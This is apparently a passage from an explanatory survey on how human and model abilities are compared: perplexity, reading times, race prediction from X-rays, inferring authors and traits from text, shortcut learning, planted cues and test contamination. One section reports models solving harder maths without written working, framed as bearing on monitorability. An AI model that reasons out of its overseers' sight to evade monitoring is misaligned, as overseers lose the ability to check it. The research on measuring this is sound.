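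People's measured perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's, but this result is less reliable than the one on accuracy. It comes from only 120 passages and assumes that all the players had the same probabilities in mind. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. The method penalizes overconfidence heavily. A player who gives the right token a 1% chance against its rival is treating the rival as 99 times as likely, compared with only 9 times for a player who gives it 10%. The small number of proposals per passage has the opposite effect, making any predictor look better than it is. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity is probably high but that they have no good way to measure it precisely.

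Their estimate replaced a worse one from a 2020 presentation, which put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. By those figures, people would have been the better predictors. The figure of 12 came from a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings for much weaker models and extended it far beyond the data.

One critic objected that the game hardly measures the brain's predictions. The player has to read a screen, turn a vague expectation into an explicit guess and enter it, while the model receives and outputs tokens directly. The brain may therefore predict words much better than the person can report. The reply was that calculators beat people at arithmetic even though they don't have to read the sum off a page. The reply seems more relevant to oversight, since overseers can act only on what they notice. But the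 critic's suggestion about people is reasonable, and researchers can examine it without asking anyone to guess.

### What reading times reveal

People read a predictable word faster than an unexpected one, whether or not they are trying to predict it. Researchers measure reading time by having readers press a key to reveal each word, or by tracking how long their eyes rest on it. They then check how well a model's loss on each word (called surprisal in this field) accounts for the reading times. A model whose predictions match readers' expectations should fit well.

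In earlier studies, language models that predicted text better also fitted people's reading times better, but since about 2022, better predictors have fitted worse. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reproduced both trends with models of many sizes and amounts of training. It used one set of reading times for articles and short stories and another for newspaper editorials. In both, the fit improved with the models' accuracy up to a point and then declined. An earlier study by Oh and a colleague found the best fit at about two billion training tokens, whereas Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, was trained on as many as 15 trillion.

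Words are more predictable to the stronger models than to human readers. If the brain unconsciously predicted words as well as these models do, the models' fit to reading times should have kept improving as they got stronger, but it did not. This evidence is indirect, because reading times depend on more than prediction, but it counts against the idea that people lost the guessing game only because they had to type their guesses.

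Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory of the training text. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", while many readers expect only a city name. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 3's training text. A model can also sometimes memorise a passage that appears only a handful of times in its training text.

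Three findings support this explanation. Models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the gap is wider for larger models. Models trained on less text fit reading times better. Some extra training on biology and physics textbooks helps a model match readers who know those subjects, but too much makes the match worse.

The finding about names is only a correlation, since nobody checked which facts the readers knew, and names differ from other words in many ways. For the other two findings, researchers did change the training text, but that affects more than the number of facts a model can recall. A model trained on less text may also be worse at grammar or style.

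The other kind is short-term memory of the current text. A transformer can access its representation of every earlier word in its context, which may hold tens of thousands or even millions of words, and these representations don't fade. People and models have been compared directly on this kind of memory. When a passage occurs twice in a text, models give the words of the second occurrence probabilities close to 1. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Readers also slow down at "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal did what, and models' probabilities don't predict this slowdown.

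Researchers have also weakened the models' memory by making them attend mainly to recent words or by showing them only the last few. This usually improves the fit to reading times, though not in every study. The improvement is good evidence that the models' memory contributes to the mismatch, but weaker evidence about readers, because most of the reading times come from ordinary texts in which nobody varied how much the reader had to remember. Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary. They propose asking readers which facts they know, and timing them on texts that refer back to a list, while varying how long the list is and how far back it appears.

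### Race from X-rays

A network can also infer something from a medical image that most radiologists thought the image didn't show. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Their three main collections of chest X-rays came from more than 200,000 patients.

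The researchers report results as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score for "Black" to a randomly chosen patient who identifies as Black than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, even when the researchers tested the network on a different collection from the one it had trained on, and 0.81 for mammograms.

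Gichoya and colleagues found no simple explanation for the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and some signal remained even in a picture of 4 by 4 pixels. The networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, which the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays.

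There is much less evidence on how well people do the task. The main text gives no scores for radiologists and relies on what it calls a "widely held, but tacit, belief" that the task is almost impossible. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on medical images states that radiologists perform at chance. That is plausible, but radiologists have never had a reason to learn the task, whereas the networks had tens of thousands of labelled examples. Once Pfungst knew what to look for, he learned to see the head movements that had signalled to Clever Hans. Radiologists might also improve if they practised with feedback.

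It's also unclear what the networks detect. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), researchers in one earlier study could identify race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, and another study found that the patient's position for the X-ray was a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing in words how two sets of images differ, attributes race prediction largely to such non-biological differences. But Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still identify race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so the question remains open for chest X-rays.

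Results for the heart point more clearly to side cues. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and poorly at other institutions. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks classified race from heart MRI scans using mainly regions outside the heart. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance.

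If the cue is posture or brightness, a radiologist could probably see it when told where to look. The network's advantage would then be in noticing that the cue was useful. A similar advantage may explain the finding in *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Any nurse can read a patient's pulse, but can't easily compare the readings of thousands of patients to find a slight difference between groups.

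### Personal traits and authors from text

Language models can also work out things about a writer that the writer never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They labelled up to eight traits per profile themselves, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of birth, for a total of 1,184 labels. They then asked nine language models to infer the same traits from the comments. The best model's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched about 95% of the time.

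These figures can't show that a model infers traits better than people do, because people wrote the answer key. If a model correctly inferred a trait the labellers had missed, the scoring either left it out or counted it as an error. Unlike the models, the labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases. Staab and colleagues report several cases in which a model inferred from the text alone what the labellers had needed extra information to find, but they describe the models overall as close to expert human performance.

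The models' clear advantage is in speed and cost. They did the work about 240 times faster than people and 100 times more cheaply. At that speed, the labelling, which took people 112 hours, would take 28 minutes. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that the risk isn't unique to language models, which only speed up what a person could already do. That seems a fair reading of the experiment, though at the labellers' pace of about 13 minutes per profile, a person would need about a century of full-time work to profile a million strangers.

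*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines a language model's reasoning with statistical measures of writing style, and reports high accuracy at identifying who wrote news articles. Its headline results don't include a comparison with human readers.

Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested people as well as models in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. In double-blind review, the scientists who judge a paper aren't told who wrote it, and the authors aren't told who judged it. The task was to pick a paper's last-named author from five names, given the paper's title and abstract. Twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields did this for five papers each. The models were Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, and the papers were published after the models' documented training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised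 the answers.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the true author was among the first one, two, three or four names in the ranking. I added the scores expected from random guessing for comparison.

| Who ranked the names | First | First two | First three | First four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 11 | 23 | 41 | 61 |
| Blind guessing | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Qwen, other names from the same field | 42 | 62 | 76 | 88 |
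| Qwen, other names from any field | 69 | 84 | 92 | 96 |

It is safer to describe Qwen's 42% as twice as good as guessing than as a nearly fourfold improvement on the human researchers' 11%, which is how Gloire and Mitra describe it. The human researchers did worse than guessing in every column. If the 100 judgements were independent, random guessing would produce a score as low as 11 only about one time in 80. Either something about the names misled the participants, or the scoring worked against them. For example, a person who gives three names no confidence hasn't ranked those three, so the result depends on how ties are scored.

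The source of Qwen's advantage is also uncertain. Gloire and Mitra think that the models pick up on how scientists frame problems, and say that the test excluded cues from writing style. But an abstract still contains its authors' wording, so the test can't separate style from framing. It also can't separate either one from memory of who works on what. The people and the models saw only the candidates' names, so a researcher who had never heard of the five had nothing to go on, while a model may have read earlier papers by all of them. The rise from 42% to 69% when the other names came from any field suggests that much of the success comes from matching names to topics. Gloire and Mitra accept that senior scholars who know a field well might do better than the people they tested.

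### Mathematics without written working

A model that writes a chain of thought can use the text as scratch paper. Without a chain of thought, the model has to do all its calculation inside the network, with limited computation per token. Researchers can measure how much it can calculate this way by telling it to give the answer immediately.

For *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, compared the problems models can solve without written working with the time people would need for them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics-contest student about 40 minutes. For the models tested earlier, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

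Both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took. For example, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expressed difficulty as the time a person would need, and estimated the difficulty at which a model gets half the problems right. If a model answers 90% of one-minute problems, 50% of four-minute problems and 10% of fifteen-minute problems, its time horizon is four minutes. Greenblatt got the times by asking another model, Claude Opus 4.5, how long a typical entrant in a well-known American contest would need for each problem, rather than by timing people. He thought its answers looked roughly reasonable.

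This kind of comparison favours people in one respect, because contest students work on paper. A student working in their head would presumably manage only much easier problems, so the model's lead on this ability is probably larger than the figures suggest. But 40 minutes is how long the student's method takes, and a model might use a shorter one, such as recognising a familiar type of problem and recalling the result that settles it. Concluding that GPT-6 Astra does 40 minutes' worth of human reasoning inside the network would therefore require the same-strategy assumption. The increase from 6 to 40 minutes doesn't depend on that assumption, as long as both estimates used the same scale, and it is a large change in what a model can do without writing anything down.

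### Having an ability and using it

Each of these studies tested the ability directly, so none of them can show that a model uses it in other tasks. Qwen can pick a paper's likely author from five names, but it may or may not take the author into account when asked to review the paper. A model that can solve a problem without written working may still rely on the working when it writes some.

Researchers have examined this gap most closely with X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues worried that a network trained to diagnose disease might also detect race, and that this might affect its diagnoses. Earlier studies had found that such networks were more likely to wrongly classify Black patients as healthy. To look for a connection, Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained on diagnosis, froze all but the last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. This worked, which means the network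 contained information about race.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue that training a new last layer to predict a patient's group doesn't by itself show that the original network uses group information to diagnose disease. Suppose the frozen part of the network turns each X-ray into two numbers, u and v, and the original last layer diagnoses disease by adding them. A patient with u = 3 and v = 1 gets the same disease score, 4, as a patient with u = 1 and v = 3. A new last layer that subtracts v from u can tell them apart, because it gives them 2 and −2. If patients from one group usually resemble the first patient and patients from another usually resemble the second, the new layer will predict the group well, even though the difference it uses has no effect on the diagnosis.

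Unequal error rates aren't conclusive either, because the groups in the usual test collections differ in age and in how common each disease is, which alone can make error rates unequal. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to even out these differences, only some of the disparity between groups disappeared.

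## Experiments that plant or remove a cue

A network that can detect race in an X-ray may or may not use that cue when diagnosing disease. An experimenter can find out by changing the cue while keeping the intended task and its correct answer the same. If the model's answer changes, the model was using the cue. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans when he blocked the horse's view of the questioner but kept asking the same kind of question.

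*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the method to language models that can choose to run a computer program while answering. Each test question comes in two versions, one plain and one with a line in front of it that usually accompanies programming, such as the header of a code notebook. The measure is

Δ = (share of questions on which the model runs a program, with the cue) − (the same share, without the cue)

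Suppose a model runs a program on 10 of 100 trivia questions without the header, and on 60 of the same questions with it. Then Δ is 0.5. None of the questions needed a program, so the header accounts for the extra 50 runs.

An experiment that plants a cue needs a control, because any added text might change some answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models on prompts in which a source backs a wrong option, and on prompts with neutral filler. A model may switch to the same wrong option after the filler, so only the additional switches on prompts with the source are evidence that the source swayed it.

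### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested an assumption many researchers once held, that image networks recognize objects by shape. They first removed the texture from images and showed only silhouettes or outlines to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard image networks. The networks did much worse than people. But they had been trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar format might have caused the drop.

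The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures in which the shape came from one object and the texture from another. A program repainted the first object with the surface of the second, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right answer.

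Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' figures ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The networks relied on texture largely because it was nearly enough to identify the objects in their training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without the long-range arrangement that makes up a shape. Its top five guesses from 1,000 labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary photographs. People were not tested on the same patches, but it is hard to imagine a person doing as well. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it relied on shape 81% of the time.

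### Half a question, and shared words

Researchers have also tested language systems by removing part of the question. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Researchers built the tests by giving paid workers a first sentence and asking them to write a second sentence of each kind. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, the true sentence mentioned "at least three people", the false one said she was not taking any money, and the open one said she was providing for her family.

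Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program to choose the label from the second sentence alone. It scored 67.0% on a test called SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied test, it scored 52% to 54%, against about 35% for the most common label. The workers who wrote the second sentences had tended to use words like "nobody" in false sentences and vague words like "outdoors" in true ones, and to make the open ones longer. The example in their instructions, which turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", may have encouraged this.

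If a program can answer questions after seeing only half of each, the questions contain a cue, but other systems may not use it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI into the questions their program got right and those it got wrong. The best system that saw whole questions scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that this system used the cue too, but the second group may simply be harder, since the groups contain different questions rather than the same questions with and without the cue. The split may also have created new cues in the second group. For example, if a tester removes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence isn't false.

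McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "true" whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. In the MultiNLI training data, this rule was right for 2,158 examples and wrong for 261. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs that share words in this way, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors."

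Four systems, including BERT, were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would score 50%. BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctors" and "the lawyer". Earlier work had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the component ability it needed but did not use it here.

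HANS was harder for people too. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, compared with the 92% that an earlier study reported for similar workers on MultiNLI. But the HANS workers did about equally well when the rule was right (75%) and when it was wrong (77%), so they were probably not following it. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Neither shortcut requires a superhuman ability, but both experiments showed that systems could score well on the usual tests without the competence those tests were meant to measure. The problem remains when language models write the questions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that programs could label model-written sentences without seeing the first half of the question.

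### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

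One reason was that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of X-rays) than in the NIH data (1.2%). Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital. When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

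Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and changed how unevenly they divided the cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

In the last row, 99% of patients with pneumonia but only about 47% of the others came from Mount Sinai. Knowing the hospital and nothing else would therefore give an AUC of

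0.5 + (0.99 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.76

which already beats the network trained on evenly divided cases. The usual test therefore rewarded the networks for using the hospital, and the Indiana test did not. How far performance in Indiana fell is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The plausible range is 0.645 to 0.819 for the first row and 0.552 to 0.730 for the last.

Some of the cues were easy to see. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of each X-ray, and the markers differed between hospitals. But most parts of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital even without the marker, perhaps because of differences in image processing or compression. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The researchers discovered why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used different makes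 of scanner, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. The reversal was easy to see, but it has no medical meaning and nobody had been looking for it.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses an experiment to argue that the alterations often contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. Many researchers had regarded the errors as glitches.

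1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and picked a class at random, say "cat".
3. They adjusted the pixels, within a small fixed limit, to make the network classify the picture as a cat. To a person it still looked like the same dog.
4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
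6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A person who studied this training set would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs, and learn nothing about what a cat looks like. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained in the normal way and 10% for guessing. On a selection of larger photographs from ImageNet, the new network got 87.9% right and the normal one 96.6%.

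The new network had almost nothing to learn from except the alterations, yet it succeeded on ordinary photographs. Some of the same patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If the alterations had been only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned those quirks and failed, because ordinary photographs don't contain them.

In this version, altering a dog to be classified as a cat may also make its visible features very slightly more like a cat's, which could help the network classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ruled out this explanation with a fixed scheme in which, for example, every dog was altered and labelled as a cat, and every cat as a ship. The visible shape of a dog then always went with the label "cat", so a network that relied on shape would classify ordinary dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network still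 classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 64.4% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, so it had learned the hidden patterns even though visible ones also predicted the labels perfectly.

Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns mathematically. Let a feature f turn a picture x into a number, and let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if it points the right way on average:

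E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after the most damaging alteration δ within the allowed limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a feature favors the correct label by 0.5 on average, and a change too small to see can shift it by 2 toward the wrong label. Its worst-case average is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it helps the network classify ordinary photographs but misleads it under attack. Ordinary training rewards the network for using helpful features, whether or not they withstand such changes.

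Different networks seem to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the types that learned most from those pictures.

Not all adversarial alterations contain useful patterns, since another researcher constructed some that taught a new network nothing useful. People may also detect more in such pictures than they expect. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people matched the machine's labels well above chance on pictures made by two adversarial methods. But in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, a person inspecting the training pictures would have wrongly concluded that a network could learn nothing useful from them.

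### The same tests on language models

Later language models have overcome some of these shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on Shortcut Suite, which covers six kinds of cue. GPT-4 was right on every HANS pair where the simple word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. It did less well on two narrower versions of the rule. When the second sentence repeated an unbroken run of words from the first, GPT-4 scored 95.8% on pairs where the rule gave the right answer and 73.5% where it gave the wrong one. When the second sentence repeated a complete clause, the scores were 96.7% and 80.0%.

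GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary inference questions fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence. That phrase is true, so it shouldn't change the right answer. But the six phrases also included "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", which are not obviously true. A careful reader might reasonably say that the first sentence doesn't establish them, so part of the drop may be due to the choice of phrases.

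Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on the misleading clauses from 80% to 94% but lowered its score on the misleading runs of words from 73.5% to 61.3%. With the added phrases, its score improved only to 58.3%.

Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models relied more on shortcuts. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the same in several other studies. But in Yuan and colleagues' results, the effect depends on the prompt. The table shows scores for Meta's Llama 2 on HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

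| Size of Llama 2 (parameters) | No examples in the prompt | Three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40.0% | 75.3% |
| 13 billion | 42.2% | 48.5% |
| 70 billion | 40.7% | 3.6% |

Model size made almost no difference when the prompt had no examples, but with examples, the largest model did worst by far. One explanation in the survey is that larger models learn more from the examples, including any accidental patterns.

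Song and colleagues also describe a test of ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13 places), but fewer than 3% of those that used any other shift. For a person with a written alphabet, a shift of 12 takes no more skill than a shift of 13. Someone who tested GPT-4 only on the common shifts would have wrongly concluded that it had a general method for decoding these ciphers.

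### Nested sentences

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested whether models work out who did what from grammar or from what usually happens. They paired sentences that have the same structure but differ in plausibility. For example, "The cat that the dog chased meowed" describes ordinary behaviour, whereas "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" does not. The sentences had up to six nested clauses, and the questions about them ranged from who did what to chains of cause and effect.

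Three models that answered without a chain of thought did about equally well, on average, on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two levels of nesting. At six levels, they did about nine percentage points better on the plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues also report median gaps of 14.6 points for DeepSeek-V3, 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these medians overstate the difference. Averaged over all levels and difficulties, Claude scored about 8 points higher on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and nearly all of that difference came from the easy questions.

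The table shows Claude's scores on the most deeply nested sentences. Easy questions were about who did what. Medium questions were about the number of characters or required following a link between clauses.

| Questions | Chain of thought | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | no | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Easy | yes | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium | no | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Medium | yes | 84.1% | 71.0% |

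Reasoning almost closed the gap on easy questions. On medium ones, it raised both scores but created a gap where there had been none. Plausibility could also lower scores. When a question asked about the consequence of someone's involvement, the three models without a chain of thought averaged 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones, perhaps because they gave a familiar outcome instead of the one in the sentence.

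The paired sentences differ in their nouns and verbs as well as in plausibility, so rare verbs or unusual combinations of words may also make a sentence harder. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that models depend on familiar language, but it doesn't show which part of the familiarity matters.

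The comparison with people is weak. Twenty-four volunteers each read one sentence, so each human score comes from 18 answers. On plausible sentences, people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and then 72% as the nesting got deeper. The rise at the deepest level probably reflects the particular sentences more than how people read.

### Training on flawed questions

Shortcuts in training data can make a model look much more capable than it is. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A typical question describes people moving objects, then asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are.

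On a test called Hi-ToM, a model that researchers had trained did better on questions with three or four layers of belief than on those with one or two, the reverse of what one would expect from reasoning. The researchers then found a simple rule that answers 95% of Hi-ToM correctly without using most of the layers. The rule is to give the object's location when the outermost person in the question leaves the scene.

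They then trained small models on another flawed set, ExploreToM, and tested them on both. The ranges cover three training methods.

| Model size (parameters) | ExploreToM, before | ExploreToM, after | Hi-ToM, before | Hi-ToM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 49.5% | 93–96% | 38.5% | 31–33% |
| 7 billion | 62.0% | 94–96% | 43.6% | 34–35% |

Taken alone, the ExploreToM scores would misleadingly suggest that the models had nearly mastered theory of mind. All three training methods gave the same pattern, which suggests that the data caused it. The lower Hi-ToM score shows that the training didn't carry over to another test. It is weaker evidence that the models became worse at reasoning about minds, because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own. As separate evidence on reasoning, Zhong and colleagues report that a model acting as judge rated the chains of thought lower after training on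 ExploreToM than before it. Training on sets without known shortcuts, by contrast, could improve scores on other tests.

Researchers can also plant a cue in a model's training text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied openings such as "Okay" and "Alright", which begin many of the worked solutions in the training text of Olmo, an open model. Starting Olmo's answer with one of these words improves its mathematics. When the researchers changed "Alright" to "Duck" throughout the text and trained the model on it, "Duck" became nearly as effective as "Alright". When they also placed "Alright" before one-letter answers on flashcards, starting with "Alright" made the model do worse than starting with no cue. An overseer who read only the mathematics problem would have no reason to think either word mattered.

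### Newer models without the picture

A modern version of the half-question experiment removes the images from tests that combine images with text. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge, without seeing the images. The researchers also trained a smaller model on the text of some test questions and tested it on the rest, again without images. The training raised the smaller model's score by 17.9 points on one test of spatial understanding and 13.1 points on another, but hardly helped on MMMU. The two spatial tests contained patterns that a model could learn from the questions. On MMMU, GPT-4o probably relied more on general knowledge.

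Medical tests have the same weakness. *NeuroQA* (2026) cites a finding by Asadi and colleagues that frontier models kept 70% to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when the images were removed. NeuroQA is a test on brain scans, and its designers tried to remove textual cues. Guessing scores 39.5% on it, and the best method without images scores 49.4%. Clinicians who answered 100 of the questions averaged 48.9%. A system could therefore match the clinicians' score without looking at a scan, and a hospital that took that score as a sign of clinical skill would be misled.

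Models that score the same on medical questions with images can differ in how much they rely on the images. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals and tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Some that had scored about the same with images scored very differently without them. A high score without images doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because the written description of a patient may be enough for a diagnosis. It is stronger evidence of a shortcut on questions that a doctor couldn't answer without the image.

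### When an unintended cue is good evidence

People use shortcuts too. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues describe students who learn a book by rote and do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. People also recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, although they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" wrongly said that Jerry had played the violin. So using a shortcut doesn't by itself show that a model works in an inhuman way.

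Some unintended cues are useful. An elephant's skin is real evidence that an animal is an elephant, and the hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found helped to classify photographs the network had never seen. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people, and a system that uses only the cues people use may be unable to do so.

Even the hospital can be legitimate evidence, since a doctor who knows that pneumonia is common among its patients should take that into account. Relying on it becomes a problem when the network moves to a hospital with a different pneumonia rate, or when the doctor doesn't know that the network has already used it. If the doctor then adjusts the network's result for the local rate, they count the same evidence twice.

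Zech and colleagues give another example that depends on how the result will be used. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on later X-rays. A network that detects drains could score well on a collection with many treated patients, but it might miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

### Cues nobody thought to vary

The tester has to guess which cue to change, as with the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues had to suspect that models relied on texture before they could set it against shape, and McCoy and colleagues had to suspect that models relied on word overlap before they could write HANS.

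Zhong and colleagues partly automated the search for cues by asking a language model to propose simple rules for each set of theory-of-mind questions. They turned the rules into programs and tested them on questions the model hadn't seen. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 points. The method found shortcuts in four of the eight sets. They estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, but nobody can calculate such a percentage for cues that no person or model has yet described.

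Other designs don't require anyone to name the cue. A program trained on questions without their pictures can pick up any pattern it can learn from the text, so a score above chance shows that the text contains a cue, even if nobody knows what it is. Testing at a new hospital changes the scanners, markers and image processing together, but it leaves in place any cue that the hospitals share, such as the drains that doctors everywhere use to treat collapsed lungs.

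## Audits of memorised answers and long-text recall

The experiments in the last section changed part of the question, but a memorised answer is harder to deal with because it is stored in the model. Developers also rarely publish the training text, so outsiders usually can't search it for the answer. Auditors therefore compare a model's results on questions it may have seen with its results on questions it can't have seen, or ask it for details it could only have memorised.

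### Fresh copies of an old test

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models answered over 95% of its test questions correctly, and many researchers suspected that the questions had leaked into training text. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from a language model.

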